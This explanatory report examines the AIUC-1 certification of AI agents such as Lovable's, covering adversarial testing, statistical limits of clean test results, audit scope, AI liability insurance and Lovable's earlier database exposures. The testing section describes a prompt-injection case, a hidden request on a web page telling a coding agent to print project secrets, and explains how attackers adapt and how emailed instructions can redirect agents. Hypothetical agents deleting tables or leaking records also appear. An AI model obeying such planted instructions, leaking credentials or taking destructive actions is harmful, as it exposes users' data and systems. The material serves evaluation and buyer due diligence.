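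Quarterly testing is frequent for compliance work. SOC 2 reports usually come once a year. Some events call for reassessment even sooner. In its submission, AIUC listed several that should lead a bank to reassess an agent: a new model, model version or model provider, new tools, different permissions, changes to the agent's instructions, and a serious incident.

The two Anthropic models that Lovable has added since July would both count. Lovable should have approved and tested them internally first, but outside testers might not see a new model until the next quarterly round, up to three months later. AIUC advised banks to reassess the affected parts when the change happens.

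Limebear notes that AIUC may test agents against newly discovered threats each time it revises the standard. But a new rule that requires an auditor to read policies or code could wait much longer to be checked, because the audit is yearly. If AIUC added such a rule in October 2026, an auditor on that schedule might not check Lovable against it until July 2027.

### What the testers do

In adversarial testing, testers try known attack patterns on the deployed system and observe what the agent does, as Fieldguide's *What AIUC-1 certification means for AI in audit* explains. They might check whether it invents a citation, follows a hidden instruction or carries data from one workflow into another. ElevenLabs adds that the scenarios come from documented failures of real AI systems.

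For a coding agent, a tester might set up a project containing a fake payment key and ask the agent to follow a tutorial on a web page. The tester hides a request near the bottom of the page, asking the agent to print all the project's settings "for debugging". The agent fails if it prints the key. The tester can then turn this one idea into dozens of tests by rewording the request, translating it, putting it in a code comment or splitting it across two pages.

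The July text of AIUC-1 requires outside testing at least quarterly in six areas. The first, B001, covers adversarial attacks such as prompt injection, jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules) and malicious tool calls. The other five cover harmful outputs (C010), outputs outside the agent's intended purpose (C011), any other serious risks on the company's own list (C012), invented information (D002) and unauthorised tool calls (D004).

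None of the six mentions the security of generated code. C012 is the most natural place to test for it, but would cover it only if the company had put insecure code on its risk list. Lovable apparently did something like this, since it names secure code generation, secrets protection and hallucinations among the risks in its adversarial testing.

These requirements also don't set a pass mark. The company must have the tests done, record the results and follow up on them. Under B001, it assigns each problem an owner and a deadline based on the problem's severity. AIUC may well apply its own threshold when deciding whether to issue a certificate, but a buyer can't find that threshold in the standard's text.

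Harvey's *The First Certified AI Agents in Legal* reports that the company's AI system for lawyers passed with "zero critical failures". That wording does not rule out failures that the testers considered less than critical.

### Why the published counts differ

Certified companies often publish how many tests they went through, and the numbers vary widely. ElevenLabs says the certification process includes more than 5,000 simulations, and reports 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories for its own agents. Harvey reports more than 3,000 unique tests, against 86 risk categories and 73 attack categories. UiPath, which makes office automation software, announced a figure of more than 2,000 tests (UiPath, 2026). A few months earlier, it had said the quarterly testing covered more than 1,000 scenarios.

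These numbers can all be correct. The tests depend on what an agent can do, so a voice agent faces some that would not apply to a tool that processes invoices. AIUC also keeps adding tests. The companies are probably counting different things too, because they variously refer to "simulations", "tests", "evaluations" and "scenarios". If a tester rewords one scenario 50 times, that could reasonably count as one scenario or 50 tests.

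Two hundred carefully chosen attacks can reveal more than 5,000 minor variations do, so the test counts don't show that ElevenLabs went through a test more than twice as hard as UiPath's. The number of tests does matter statistically, however, and even the best possible result has limits that are easy to calculate.

### What a clean result can show

Suppose an agent has some fixed probability p of failing a test, and that each test is independent of the others. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

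(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests.

The table applies the rule to the published counts, on the generous assumption that the agent never failed.

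| Company | Published number of tests | Upper bound on failure rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 5,835 | 0.05%, or 1 in about 1,900 |
| Harvey | 3,000+ | 0.10%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| UiPath | 2,000+ | 0.15%, or 1 in about 670 |

A single failure makes the bound noticeably worse. With one failure in 2,000 tests, for example, it rises from 0.15% to about 0.24%.

The bounds are also much weaker for any particular risk. A buyer who only cares about leaked data learns little from thousands of tests for offensive language. If ElevenLabs' tests were spread evenly over its 14 categories, there would be about 417 in each, and finding no failures in a category would only show that its failure rate was below about 0.7%. If Harvey's 3,000 tests were spread evenly over 86 risk categories, there would be about 35 in each, and the bound would be roughly 8%. The real tests are unlikely to be spread this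 evenly, and it would be sensible for testers to run more of them on the worst risks.

These figures assume that the tests are independent, which is hard to achieve when many are variations on the same idea. For example, 5,000 tests might consist of 100 scenarios, each worded 50 ways. If an agent that withstands one version of an attack nearly always withstands the other 49, the testers learn little more than they would from 100 tests, for which the bound is 3%. The effective number of tests is somewhere between 100 and 5,000, and can't be determined from the total alone.

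Someone also has to decide whether the agent passed each test. With thousands of tests, it would be natural to have another AI model do at least some of the grading. In an international exercise reported by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time on tests of agents. Those judges are old models by now, and today's are likely to be better, but grading mistakes still affect the result. If a grader misses one failure in four, a clean record over n tests supports an upper bound of 4/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n.

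Fixing problems between rounds also makes the result harder to interpret. If a company repairs the weaknesses that a test exposed and then repeats the same test, the agent may pass because it has become more secure in general or because it now recognises those particular attacks. New tests would distinguish between the two explanations, which is a good reason for AIUC to keep updating its scenarios.

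### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three assumes that future attacks are drawn at random from the same collection as the tests. But attackers read the agent's response to each attempt, change what didn't work and try again. Once they find a method that succeeds, they can use it on every customer.

Even an unskilled attacker benefits from repetition. If an agent fails on 0.05% of attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker should need far fewer attempts, because each refusal helps them decide what to try next.

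For security, it is more useful to know whether a successful attack exists and how much work it takes to find than to know the average failure rate. A low average doesn't establish either. Suppose an agent resists every ordinary prompt injection but always obeys instructions written in a particular, unusual format. It will get a perfect score on thousands of tests that don't use that format, but the first attacker to discover the format will succeed every time.

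The failure rate could also be much lower in everyday use than in the tests, because the test scenarios are attacks and most people who use Lovable are just trying to build an app. A clean result is decent evidence that the agent resists common, known attacks, which careless or unskilled attackers are likely to use. But 3/n doesn't measure the chance that a determined attacker gets in.

AIUC could narrow this gap by giving skilled testers time to adapt their attacks, as a real attacker would. The standard allows for this, since B001 lists "structured red-teaming" as an example. The published totals don't show how many tests came from such testers and how many from a prepared collection. A buyer who sees the audit report should ask for that breakdown before asking about the total.

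### Who decides what counts as the agent?

A test result applies only to the system tested. Zeltser objects that the standard contains no definition of an AI agent, which leaves each vendor free to choose which of its products to call agents and which of those to submit. The vendor has similar freedom to choose which tools, data flows and circumstances of use the audit covers.

This could mislead a buyer. A vendor might have an agent certified with its standard tools but without the connector that lets it read a company's email. The certificate would be accurate, and the vendor could put the badge on its website. But a customer who switched on the connector would be using a combination that nobody had tested, and a stranger could give the agent instructions by email.

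AIUC has partly addressed this with guidance on scoping, which it had published by July 2026. It told the Financial Stability Board that an agent's capabilities, architecture and circumstances of use determine which requirements apply. A vendor whose agent writes code therefore shouldn't be able to avoid the rules on generated code by calling its product a chatbot. AIUC also offered the Board separate definitions of an agent and an "agentic system", which includes the agent's tools, memory, permissions, human oversight and surroundings.

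In the same submission, AIUC listed what an assessment might need to include:

- the models and their versions, with the instructions and guardrails given to them
- the data the agent can retrieve and what it remembers
- its tools, connections and ability to run code
- its credentials and permissions, and any other agents it works with
- the points where a person has to approve something
- limits on its actions, monitoring and recovery arrangements
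- the live environment and the outside companies it depends on

A certificate that came with everything on this list would largely answer Zeltser's objection, but AIUC proposed the definitions and the list as advice for banks assessing their own agents. The vendor still chooses which system to certify, and the scoping guidance restricts only which requirements it can skip after that. Sigman says companies typically start with their riskiest agent, but he does not describe this as a requirement.

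This problem is much older than AI agents. Zeltser raises the same concern about SOC 2, where companies also choose which of their services to include. A certifier can hardly force a company to submit every product at once, so the practical remedy is to publish the scope in enough detail for buyers to compare it with what they use. UiPath partly did this by naming products that went through the tests, including Agents, Autopilot and its document-processing tool, but it didn't give version numbers.

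AIUC recommended that the Board tell banks a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that "a specific AI use case is appropriately configured and controlled". So a company that buys Lovable still has to check its own settings, connections and permissions.

### What Lovable has disclosed

Lovable's July posts outline the assessment, giving the number of risks and requirements Gustafsson listed, the types of evidence, and three of the risks tested.

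Those posts omit the auditor's name, which parts of the platform the audit covered, and which models the agent was using. They also omit the number of tests, the standard for passing, and what the testers found and Lovable fixed. Lovable refers readers to its white paper for how the platform performed. That paper first appeared in May, so it can contain only the results available by then, unless Lovable and AIUC have updated it.

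Most of the missing details should exist in writing. According to Limebear, a company that completes the process receives an audit report with a full breakdown of the results. Lovable has good reasons not to publish all of it, since a list of recently fixed weaknesses would help attackers, but it could show the report to a prospective customer under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish the scope and model versions, which are less sensitive.

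Zeltser advises buyers to also ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest. For Lovable, that should now be the autumn round, when outside testers could first examine the models it had added since July.

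## What does the insurance cover, and who is insured?

The more detailed accounts describe a policy that an agent's vendor can buy after certification. The public evidence does not support The Next Web's claim that customers of a certified agent have insurance through Lloyd's. None of the detailed accounts names a Lloyd's syndicate behind AIUC's policies, and Lovable's announcements of its certificate don't mention buying a policy. Without seeing a policy from Lovable, a customer has no good reason to assume it is covered.

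### Does the certificate come with insurance?

Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends startups to job-seekers, gives the fullest account of how AIUC sells its cover. Certification makes a vendor eligible for a liability policy, but the vendor still has to buy it. The newsletter is openly enthusiastic about AIUC, so it had no reason to understate how generous the insurance is.

Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, described a similar process in a February interview. A company picks the three to five risks that worry it most and buys cover for them, according to TBPN Digest's summary of the interview, *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). If so, two vendors with the same certificate can have quite different insurance, and a third can have none.

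The order of events also suggests that the certificate doesn't automatically come with insurance. The 2025 newsletter reports that Ada, a maker of customer-service agents, had already used its AIUC-1 certificate to win over one of the world's largest social media platforms. But in February 2026, ElevenLabs announced that it was the first to have a policy based on the standard. If insurance were automatic, Ada should have had a policy first. This isn't conclusive, because ElevenLabs may only have meant that it was the first with voice agents.

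The Next Web may have based its claim on AIUC's own marketing. Gallin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15m seed round*, quotes the company as offering "liability coverage for AI vendors and their customers in case an agent fails". That could mean that the policy names the customer, who can then claim directly, or that it names only the vendor and pays what the vendor owes its customers. In the second case, the customer isn't insured and has to establish that the vendor owes it money before the insurer pays anything.

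The connection to Lloyd's has better support. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that three coverholders (firms that issue policies on behalf of Lloyd's syndicates) have launched AI liability products, and it appears to count AIUC among them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also includes AIUC in a group of specialist firms that rely mostly on Lloyd's for backing. But while the paper names the insurers behind other products, it lists only AIUC for AIUC's own product. At its launch, AIUC referred only to "the world's most trusted insurers", as Coverager noted.

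### How Lloyd's handles a policy and a claim

The money at Lloyd's comes from syndicates, groups of investors who take on shares of many risks. A company called a managing agent runs each syndicate, employs its underwriters and looks after its funds. The managing agent can authorise an outside specialist, called a coverholder, to issue policies for the syndicate.

This arrangement suits AI insurance because the firms that know how to test AI systems rarely have the capital to pay large claims. AgentInsured's guide for European companies, *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model*, describes one such firm, Armilla, which tests AI systems and sells policies under a contract with Chaucer, a Lloyd's insurer. According to AgentInsured, such a contract (a "binding authority") sets out which risks the coverholder may accept, which sectors it must refuse, and how much it may insure per customer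 and in total. The syndicate keeps the right to audit the coverholder's decisions.

Suppose a coding platform wants $5 million of cover. Its broker sends an application with test results to a coverholder, which checks that the risk falls within its authority, sets a price and issues the policy. If one syndicate backs 60% of the policy and another backs 40%, the first owes up to $3 million and the second up to $2 million, and neither has to pay the other's share.

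A coverholder can disclose who backs such a policy, as Testudo, another Lloyd's coverholder for AI risks, has done. Coverager's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity with Atrium and QBE* lists the backers as Apollo, Atrium and QBE, and gives a limit of $9.25 million for each insured company.

When the platform makes a claim, the syndicates pay it, even if the coverholder has gone out of business. Until then, the managing agents hold the premiums. IQUW (2026), an insurer in the Lloyd's market, calls this the first link in a "chain of security" and puts the assets held at this level at £92 billion. These assets make the Lloyd's name very useful to a startup like AIUC, which has raised about $40 million in total and so could not credibly promise to pay a $50 million claim by itself.

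One of the managing agents takes the lead on a claim. In a summary of its claims rules, Lloyd's (2022) asks the lead agent to classify each claim as standard or complex. A claim is complex if it will probably exceed a threshold of £1 million to £5 million, depending on the type of business, or if there is an actual or potential dispute. Many claims about AI agents would probably be complex because they could lead to a dispute, since insurers and courts have little experience of applying the policy wording.

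AIUC is an intermediary. According to Why You Should Join, the insurer collects the premium and pays the claims, while AIUC earns a commission and perhaps a bonus if claims stay low. TBPN Digest also reports that traditional insurers currently hold the risk, although Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it gathers data. The Next Web argues that somebody must be "willing to lose money if the controls fail". Here that is mainly the insurer, which affects how far the insurance keeps AIUC honest as a certifier.

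### What AIUC offers to insure

The newsletter and the interview summary list much the same risks. For a coding agent, each one raises a question that only the policy's wording can answer:

| Risk | How a coding agent might cause it | Question for the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Invented answers that cause a loss | It tells a builder that an app meets a legal rule when it doesn't | Does faulty code count as an invented answer? |
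| Data leakage | It copies customer records into a public file | Is a leak from the finished app covered, or only one by the agent? |
| Intellectual-property infringement | It puts another company's code into an app | Does the policy protect the builder as well as the vendor? |
| Wrong tool actions | It deletes a live database table | Does the policy pay to restore the data, or only for other people's claims? |
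| Harmful or defamatory output | It publishes a false statement about a competitor | What if the builder asked for the statement? |

The list suits a customer-service bot better than a coding agent, because a wrong refund causes an immediate loss, while a coding mistake can surface long afterwards. Professional liability insurance usually covers claims made while the policy is in force, whenever the mistake happened, though some policies exclude work done before a certain date. If AIUC's policies work this way, a vendor that let its policy lapse could be uninsured against later claims over code its agent wrote while the policy was in force.

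AIUC advertises cover of up to $50 million, but a particular vendor may have bought much less. The vendor also pays the first part of each loss, called the deductible or retention. Why You Should Join gives the example of an agent that makes several thousand dollars of unauthorised refunds, for which the insurer pays whatever exceeds the retention. A business policy could easily have a retention larger than that, in which case the vendor would pay for all the refunds.

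None of these accounts lists AIUC's exclusions, so it is hard to say how broad the cover is. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, and judged from public materials which threats each one covered. By their count, AIUC's policy covered the most, 44 of the 55. An AI extension to a cyber policy from the insurer Coalition covered 41, Armilla's liability policy 30 and Testudo's 22.

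The researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer named it in marketing or used a general phrase, such as "AI agent failure", that plausibly included it. They call the result an upper limit and warn that they would find much less cover under stricter rules based on the contracts. AIUC's score of 44 therefore reflects how broadly the company describes its policy.

### The ElevenLabs policy

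ElevenLabs, whose customers use its voice agents for support calls, sales and scheduling, has the best-documented AIUC policy. In a press release of 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs said it was "the first company to go live" with a policy based on AIUC-1. More than three million of its agents were in use at the time.

ElevenLabs got the certificate first. AIUC ran the 5,835 tests on the agents, and according to the release, the results gave "leading insurers" enough information about the risk to offer a policy. TBPN Digest reports that the policy covers leaked data, unauthorised advice and invented answers that lead to financial loss. ElevenLabs' example is an agent that gives a customer incorrect information.

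The release is less clear about who holds the insurance. It describes a policy that "can now underwrite the actions of AI agents deployed by ElevenLabs' customers". InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* dropped "can" and reported that the policy underwrites those actions. Both versions identify whose mistakes the policy covers but not who can claim for them. If a hotel's voice agent quotes the wrong price, the hotel might be able to claim directly from the insurer, or it might have to claim against ElevenLabs.

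Some of ElevenLabs' statements support the more generous reading. Mati Staniszewski, its co-founder, said the certificate gives the company's partners "the security framework and AI insurance coverage they need". But ElevenLabs also invites customers to have their own agents certified, and says certification "and the insurance coverage it enables" can help them deploy those agents. This would make less sense if ElevenLabs' policy already covered everything its customers did. A customer's agent has its own instructions and connections, so an insurer might reasonably want to assess it separately.

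The company also wrote that AI agents can now have insurance "just like any other employee". An employer normally insures its employees' work, but the comparison doesn't make clear whether the employer here is ElevenLabs or its customer. The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026) mentions a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee and had to settle for a special policy.

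ElevenLabs did not publish the insurers' names or the policy's limit, deductible or wording. The announcement shows that a company can use an AIUC-1 certificate to get a policy, but not how much protection the policy gives.

ElevenLabs put the insurance in its headline and mentioned the AIUC-1 certificate as the way to get it, which makes Lovable's silence about insurance more significant. To check, a customer can ask Lovable for a certificate of insurance, a routine one-page document that names the insurer, the policyholder, the limit and the dates. They should also ask whether the policy names them as an additional insured, since otherwise only Lovable may be able to claim.

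### Why ordinary insurance may not pay

Most large companies already have cyber and liability insurance, and some of it may cover a loss that an AI agent causes. But many of these policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call "silent" cover. *Ill-Fitting AI Coverage* (Banham, 2025) explains that AI risks also span several kinds of policy, so a company may have to read all of them to find out whether it is covered.

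If a coding agent leaks customer records after reading a web page containing malicious instructions, the company would probably turn to its cyber policy, which may require "unauthorized access" to a computer system. Leung and colleagues use this kind of attack, called prompt injection, as an example of how contested that wording is. The attacker never logged in, and the agent only used access that the company had given it, so the insurer could argue that no access was unauthorized. That argument would be stronger if the agent deleted a database table by mistake, because there would be no attacker.

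Technology errors and omissions insurance, which is professional liability cover for technology companies, suits the vendor better because it pays when a technology product or service fails a client. It may be less useful to a retailer that has built an internal app. Leung and colleagues note that such policies often exclude AI built in-house or provide too little cover for it.

The parties may also disagree about whose insurer should pay. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes describes a likely dispute in which the business blames the developer, and the developer replies that the business configured the agent badly or gave it too much access. With an app built on Lovable, both could be partly right.

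In July 2026 AIUC estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. The figure comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report it wrote with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations, which concludes that existing cover is "not fit for purpose". PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. AIUC has an interest in a high number, but Leung and colleagues, who declare no financial interest in the insurers, also found that a large area of silent cover remains, though they didn't estimate its share.

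#### The new exclusions

Insurers faced a similar problem with cyberattacks. The NotPetya malware of 2017 led to claims under policies that nobody had written with malware in mind, and Lloyd's then required property insurers to include or exclude cyber losses explicitly. Insurers started doing the same with AI in 2025 and 2026. Leung and colleagues list several exclusions:

- W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, filed an "absolute" AI exclusion in late 2025 for policies that protect directors, professionals and those who manage benefit plans.
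- Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions for general liability policies on 1 January 2026.
- AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial and others filed exclusions of their own.
- Some insurers of architects and engineers now exclude specifications, drawings and code that AI produced.

The absolute exclusions are much more serious for a coding agent than the Verisk exclusions, which have attracted much of the attention. The Verisk exclusions probably matter less because they apply to general liability insurance, which mainly pays for injuries, damaged property and harm from advertising, and a typical software failure causes none of these.

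*AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a talk to the Lloyd's Market Association in April, included the full text of one AI exclusion. It rules out claims that arise when "any person or entity" develops or uses AI, even if the claimant only alleges that this happened. Its examples include promises made by a chatbot, poor staff training on AI, and any product or service the company uses that incorporates AI. A company with this clause would struggle to claim for almost anything that went wrong with Lovable or an app built on it. Because the clause applies to AI use by anyone, it could even rule out a claim over a supplier's agent that the company didn't know about.

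Other insurers are adding AI cover to their policies. Rosanes reports that CFC, a specialist insurer, has explicitly included AI in its technology, professional liability and cyber policies. The broker Willis found that between January 2025 and January 2026, professional liability insurers moved away from policies that don't mention AI, towards ones that either explicitly cover it or exclude it entirely. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, describes the new cover as cautious, with higher premiums and careful limits.

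Competition may slow insurers' adoption of AI exclusions. Howard Panensky, a lawyer quoted in Reuters' *Affirmative AI insurers expand their offerings* (2025), said the cyber insurance market was soft, with insurers competing hard for customers. An insurer that excluded AI risked losing business to one that didn't. Many companies may therefore still have cyber policies that would pay for some AI losses, and they may want to check those policies before buying a separate one.

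Lovable's customers have a particular insurance problem because their staff often start using the tool without asking anyone. Leung and colleagues call this "shadow AI" and found no product that explicitly covers it, but several that exclude it. Hopkins suggests that insurers ask applicants, among other things, who will check the AI's output and what qualifications that person has. An employer whose sales staff build apps on Lovable may not be able to answer these questions well.

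#### Many claims at once

Insurers also have reason to be careful because losses from AI may not be independent, a problem that better policy wording won't fix. Insurance works best when only a few customers suffer losses in any year while the rest pay premiums. But many AI products depend on the same few models, so a fault in one model could affect thousands of customers on the same day.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $1 million each, and each policy has a 1% chance of a full loss in a year. The expected loss is $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer has only about a 0.2% chance of paying more than $20 million. If every customer relies on one model and they all fail together, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. Premiums that seemed adequate for independent losses would not cover that, and the insurer would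 go bankrupt.

Lovable uses models from several companies, so it depends less on any one of them. A fault in Lovable's own system could still damage many apps at once, and the insurer might face hundreds of claims under a single policy. Policies commonly limit the total the insurer pays in a year as well as the amount paid for each claim, so earlier claims could use up the money before another customer makes one.

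### How Armilla's cover differs

Armilla is a useful comparison because its connection to Lloyd's is public. *Armilla AI*, published by Lloyd's, confirms that the Canadian firm is a coverholder and protects both companies that use AI and the vendors that sell it. Armilla started with vendors. In late 2023, Reuters reports, it launched performance guarantees for AI products with backing from Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer, and by 2025 it was also insuring companies for their own use of AI.

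Armilla's Lloyd's policy covers legal fees and compensation when someone sues a company over faulty AI performance. The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* gives the example of Air Canada, which had to honour a discount its chatbot had made up. Armilla said its policy would have covered this if the chatbot had performed significantly below expectations.

| | AIUC | Armilla |
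|---|---|---|
| Basis for cover | AIUC-1 certificate and audit results | Armilla's own evaluation of the AI system |
| What triggers payment | A listed failure, such as a wrong tool action | A claim over AI that performed well below expectations |
| Who can be insured | The certified vendor; the customer's position is unclear | Vendors and companies that use AI |
| Highest advertised limit | $50 million | $25 million |
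| Insurers named | None | Chaucer and Axis Capital |

The condition about expectations could greatly affect who is covered. For example, if an agent wrote a faulty access rule in 2% of apps when the policy began, and a new model raised this to 8%, a customer harmed by the change would have a good argument for cover because the agent had clearly got worse. Without the new model, a customer among the original 2% would have a weaker argument, because the agent was performing as expected. As the newsletter describes it, AIUC's cover depends on the kind of failure and doesn't require the agent to get worse.

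The difference may be smaller in practice. Leung and colleagues found that Armilla's public materials also advertise cover for "AI Agent Failures", which could include a single mistake. They don't predict what either insurer would pay on a particular claim, and both companies' liability policies are too new to have much of a claims record.

Armilla is still the clearer choice for a company worried about its own use of Lovable, because Armilla openly sells policies to companies that use AI. The company could then claim on its own policy, regardless of what insurance Lovable had bought.

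### Who pays for a $2 million mistake?

Suppose a retailer uses a coding agent to change its order system, and the agent deletes a live database table. Restoring the data costs $800,000, compensating shoppers costs $700,000, and the retailer loses $500,000 in sales, for a total of $2 million. The vendor accepts that its agent was at fault. The figures, contract terms and policy terms in this example are invented, and Lovable's terms of service may differ.

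The contract limits the vendor's liability to $500,000. Software companies often include a cap like this so that one customer's loss can't ruin them. The vendor also has a liability policy with a $100,000 deductible and a $5 million limit.

The insurer pays only what the vendor legally owes. If L is the loss, C the cap and D the deductible, and the policy limit is high enough not to matter, then:

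Vendor's liability: V = the smaller of L and C

Insurer's payment: V − D, or nothing if V is less than D

Customer's uncompensated loss: L − V

Here V is $500,000, so the insurer pays $400,000, the vendor pays $100,000, and the retailer is left with a $1.5 million loss. The formula for the customer's loss includes neither the deductible nor the insurance.

| Arrangement | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Retailer's loss |
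|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 cap, no insurance | $500,000 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| $500,000 cap, vendor insured | $100,000 | $400,000 | $1,500,000 |
| No cap, no insurance | $2,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| No cap, vendor insured | $100,000 | $1,900,000 | $0 |
| $500,000 cap, retailer insured | $500,000 | $1,400,000 | $100,000 |

In the last row, the retailer has its own policy, which has the same deductible and limit and covers all three kinds of loss. Its insurer pays $1.9 million, then recovers $500,000 from the vendor, the most the contract allows. This is the only arrangement with a cap in which insurance makes a real difference to the retailer, and it is the one The Next Web's wording implies.

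The vendor's insurance can still help the retailer by making payment more likely. A young vendor might not have $500,000 to spare, especially if the same fault has harmed other customers. In the uncapped case, a vendor that could not pay $2 million might go bankrupt and leave the retailer with very little.

The retailer can fare worse than the table shows. Many contracts exclude lost sales, which would leave the retailer to bear that $500,000 even if the vendor had insurance and the contract didn't cap the vendor's liability. If the vendor denied fault, perhaps because the retailer had ignored a warning to keep backups, a court might decide that the vendor owed nothing. The vendor's insurer might then pay the vendor's lawyers, while the retailer bore the whole $2 million and its own legal costs.

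A customer that learns its vendor has insurance should therefore try to negotiate a higher cap. With $5 million of cover, the vendor in this example could accept a cap of $2 million and still pay only its $100,000 deductible. The insurer would pay the other $1.9 million, and the retailer would recover its full loss.

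## What security failures did Lovable have before it was certified?

Between May 2025 and May 2026, researchers publicly reported four sets of security failures involving Lovable. Three concerned generated apps, which customers can in principle fix themselves. These apps exposed data because their access rules were missing or wrong, or because their owners had published them to the whole internet. The other, in April 2026, was a flaw in Lovable's own platform, which only Lovable could fix. It let any user read other people's projects.

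### How a generated app reaches its database

On most websites that hold private data, a server checks what each visitor may see and fetches only that from the database. Apps built with Lovable have often had no such server and relied instead on row-level security, as in the example of the sales manager's customer database. A company called Supabase usually hosts the database.

Suppose a patient opens a clinic's booking app. The page sends the database a request for that patient's appointments, along with the app's public key. Supabase's *Securing your data* explains that if the patient has logged in, the request also carries a signed token identifying them. The database checks each row of the appointments table against a rule, such as "the patient number on this row must match the one in the token", and returns only the rows that pass.

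The rule alone has to protect the appointments because the clinic doesn't control the patient's browser. The page may request one person's appointments, but a visitor can change the request to cover everyone's. With a good rule, both requests return only the appointments that the visitor is allowed to see.

Row-level security can fail in several ways:

- Nobody switched it on for a table, so anyone with the public key can read every row.
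- A rule exists, but it lets everyone in. A scanner that checks only for the existence of a rule will report that the table is safe.
- The rule applies to some requests and not others, for example to people who have logged in but not to anonymous visitors.
- The rule is right but the row contains too much. Row-level security allows or refuses whole rows, so if a doctor's public profile shares a row with their home address, anyone who may see the profile can get the address too. Palmer (2025), in *CVE-2025-48757*, a technical notice about the first of Lovable's failures, recommends separate tables for this reason.

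Security experts have criticised the whole design. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said a company can connect users directly to a database correctly, but that "the odds of doing it correctly are extremely low" (Albergotti, 2025, *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*). Lovable defended the design in June 2025, arguing that row-level security suits AI because AI is good at SQL, the language of database rules. That is true, but the agent still has to know which users should see which data.

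### The exposed databases of 2025

On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer found that anyone could get the email addresses of about 500 users from the database of Linkable, a site made with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable. When he raised the problem on X, Lovable denied that it existed.

The next day, he and a colleague, Kody Low, checked whether other apps had the same flaw. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a script that opened the homepages of 1,645 apps in Lovable's public showcase, recorded which database addresses (endpoints) each page contacted, and tested whether those endpoints would return more data than the page had requested. The script found 303 endpoints that did, in 170 apps (10.3% of the sample). Some exposed names, phone numbers and payment details. Others exposed keys to paid services,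 which a thief could use at the app owner's expense.

The script checked only homepages and never logged in, so it probably missed some exposed data. But Palmer doesn't explain how he treated tables that were meant to be public, such as a list of products, and these could have inflated the count. The 10.3% also describes showcased apps, which may be more polished than most but are also more likely to have real users. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* later reported the result as "170 of Lovable's 1,645 apps", although the 1,645 were only a sample of the apps customers had built.

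Palmer's employer stood to gain from the finding, but other people could check it, and at least one did. On 14 April another software engineer posted that in 47 minutes he had extracted personal debt amounts, home addresses and keys from several apps that Lovable recommended.

Palmer formally notified Lovable that day, gave it 45 days, and published the flaw on 29 May as CVE-2025-48757, its number in a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The official record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, because strangers could read or change tables in generated sites without logging in. It also marks the entry as disputed, because Lovable says each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application".

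Lovable disputed who was responsible, but the reason it gave was not a denial that the data was exposed. Its argument has some merit, since companies that sell tools for building websites aren't usually responsible for what their customers publish. But the argument is weaker for Lovable, because its agent writes the code and most of its customers can't read it. In April 2025, Lovable had told users that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", while suggesting a human security review for sensitive data. Albergotti thought these mixed messages were a worse mistake than the flaw.

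The Linkable site is the best evidence against blaming inexperienced customers. Palmer wrote that a Lovable employee was actively maintaining it when he returned on 24 May. Its access rules now seemed to work for logged-in visitors but not for anonymous ones. Palmer could still read the data, and he could add a record falsely showing that he had paid. A sales manager with no training had little chance of securing a site if a Lovable employee's own site was still open two months after the first report.

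#### What Lovable changed

Lovable released a security scan on 24 April 2025. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had any access rule, so a rule that let everyone in would pass. Lovable's June post, *Secure Vibe Coding* (2025), describes a better version that used Supabase's checker to look for overly broad rules as well as missing ones. Lovable had also added an AI reviewer that read the entire app and a filter that stopped about 1,200 private keys a day from ending up in code. The company acknowledged that none of this could guarantee a secure app.

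Later, Lovable made the scan run automatically before an app is published. It takes 10 to 15 seconds and can fix some problems. As of December 2026, Lovable says the automatic checks flag missing rules and rules that let everyone in, but by default many customers can still choose to "publish anyway".

The CVE record lists Lovable as affected up to 15 April 2025, but that may not be when the company fixed the flaw, since Palmer's notice lists no fixed version and warns that later projects may have the same problem. This kind of flaw is hard to fix centrally because each app has its own database and its own rules. Improving the agent gives new apps better rules, but somebody still has to change the rules in existing apps.

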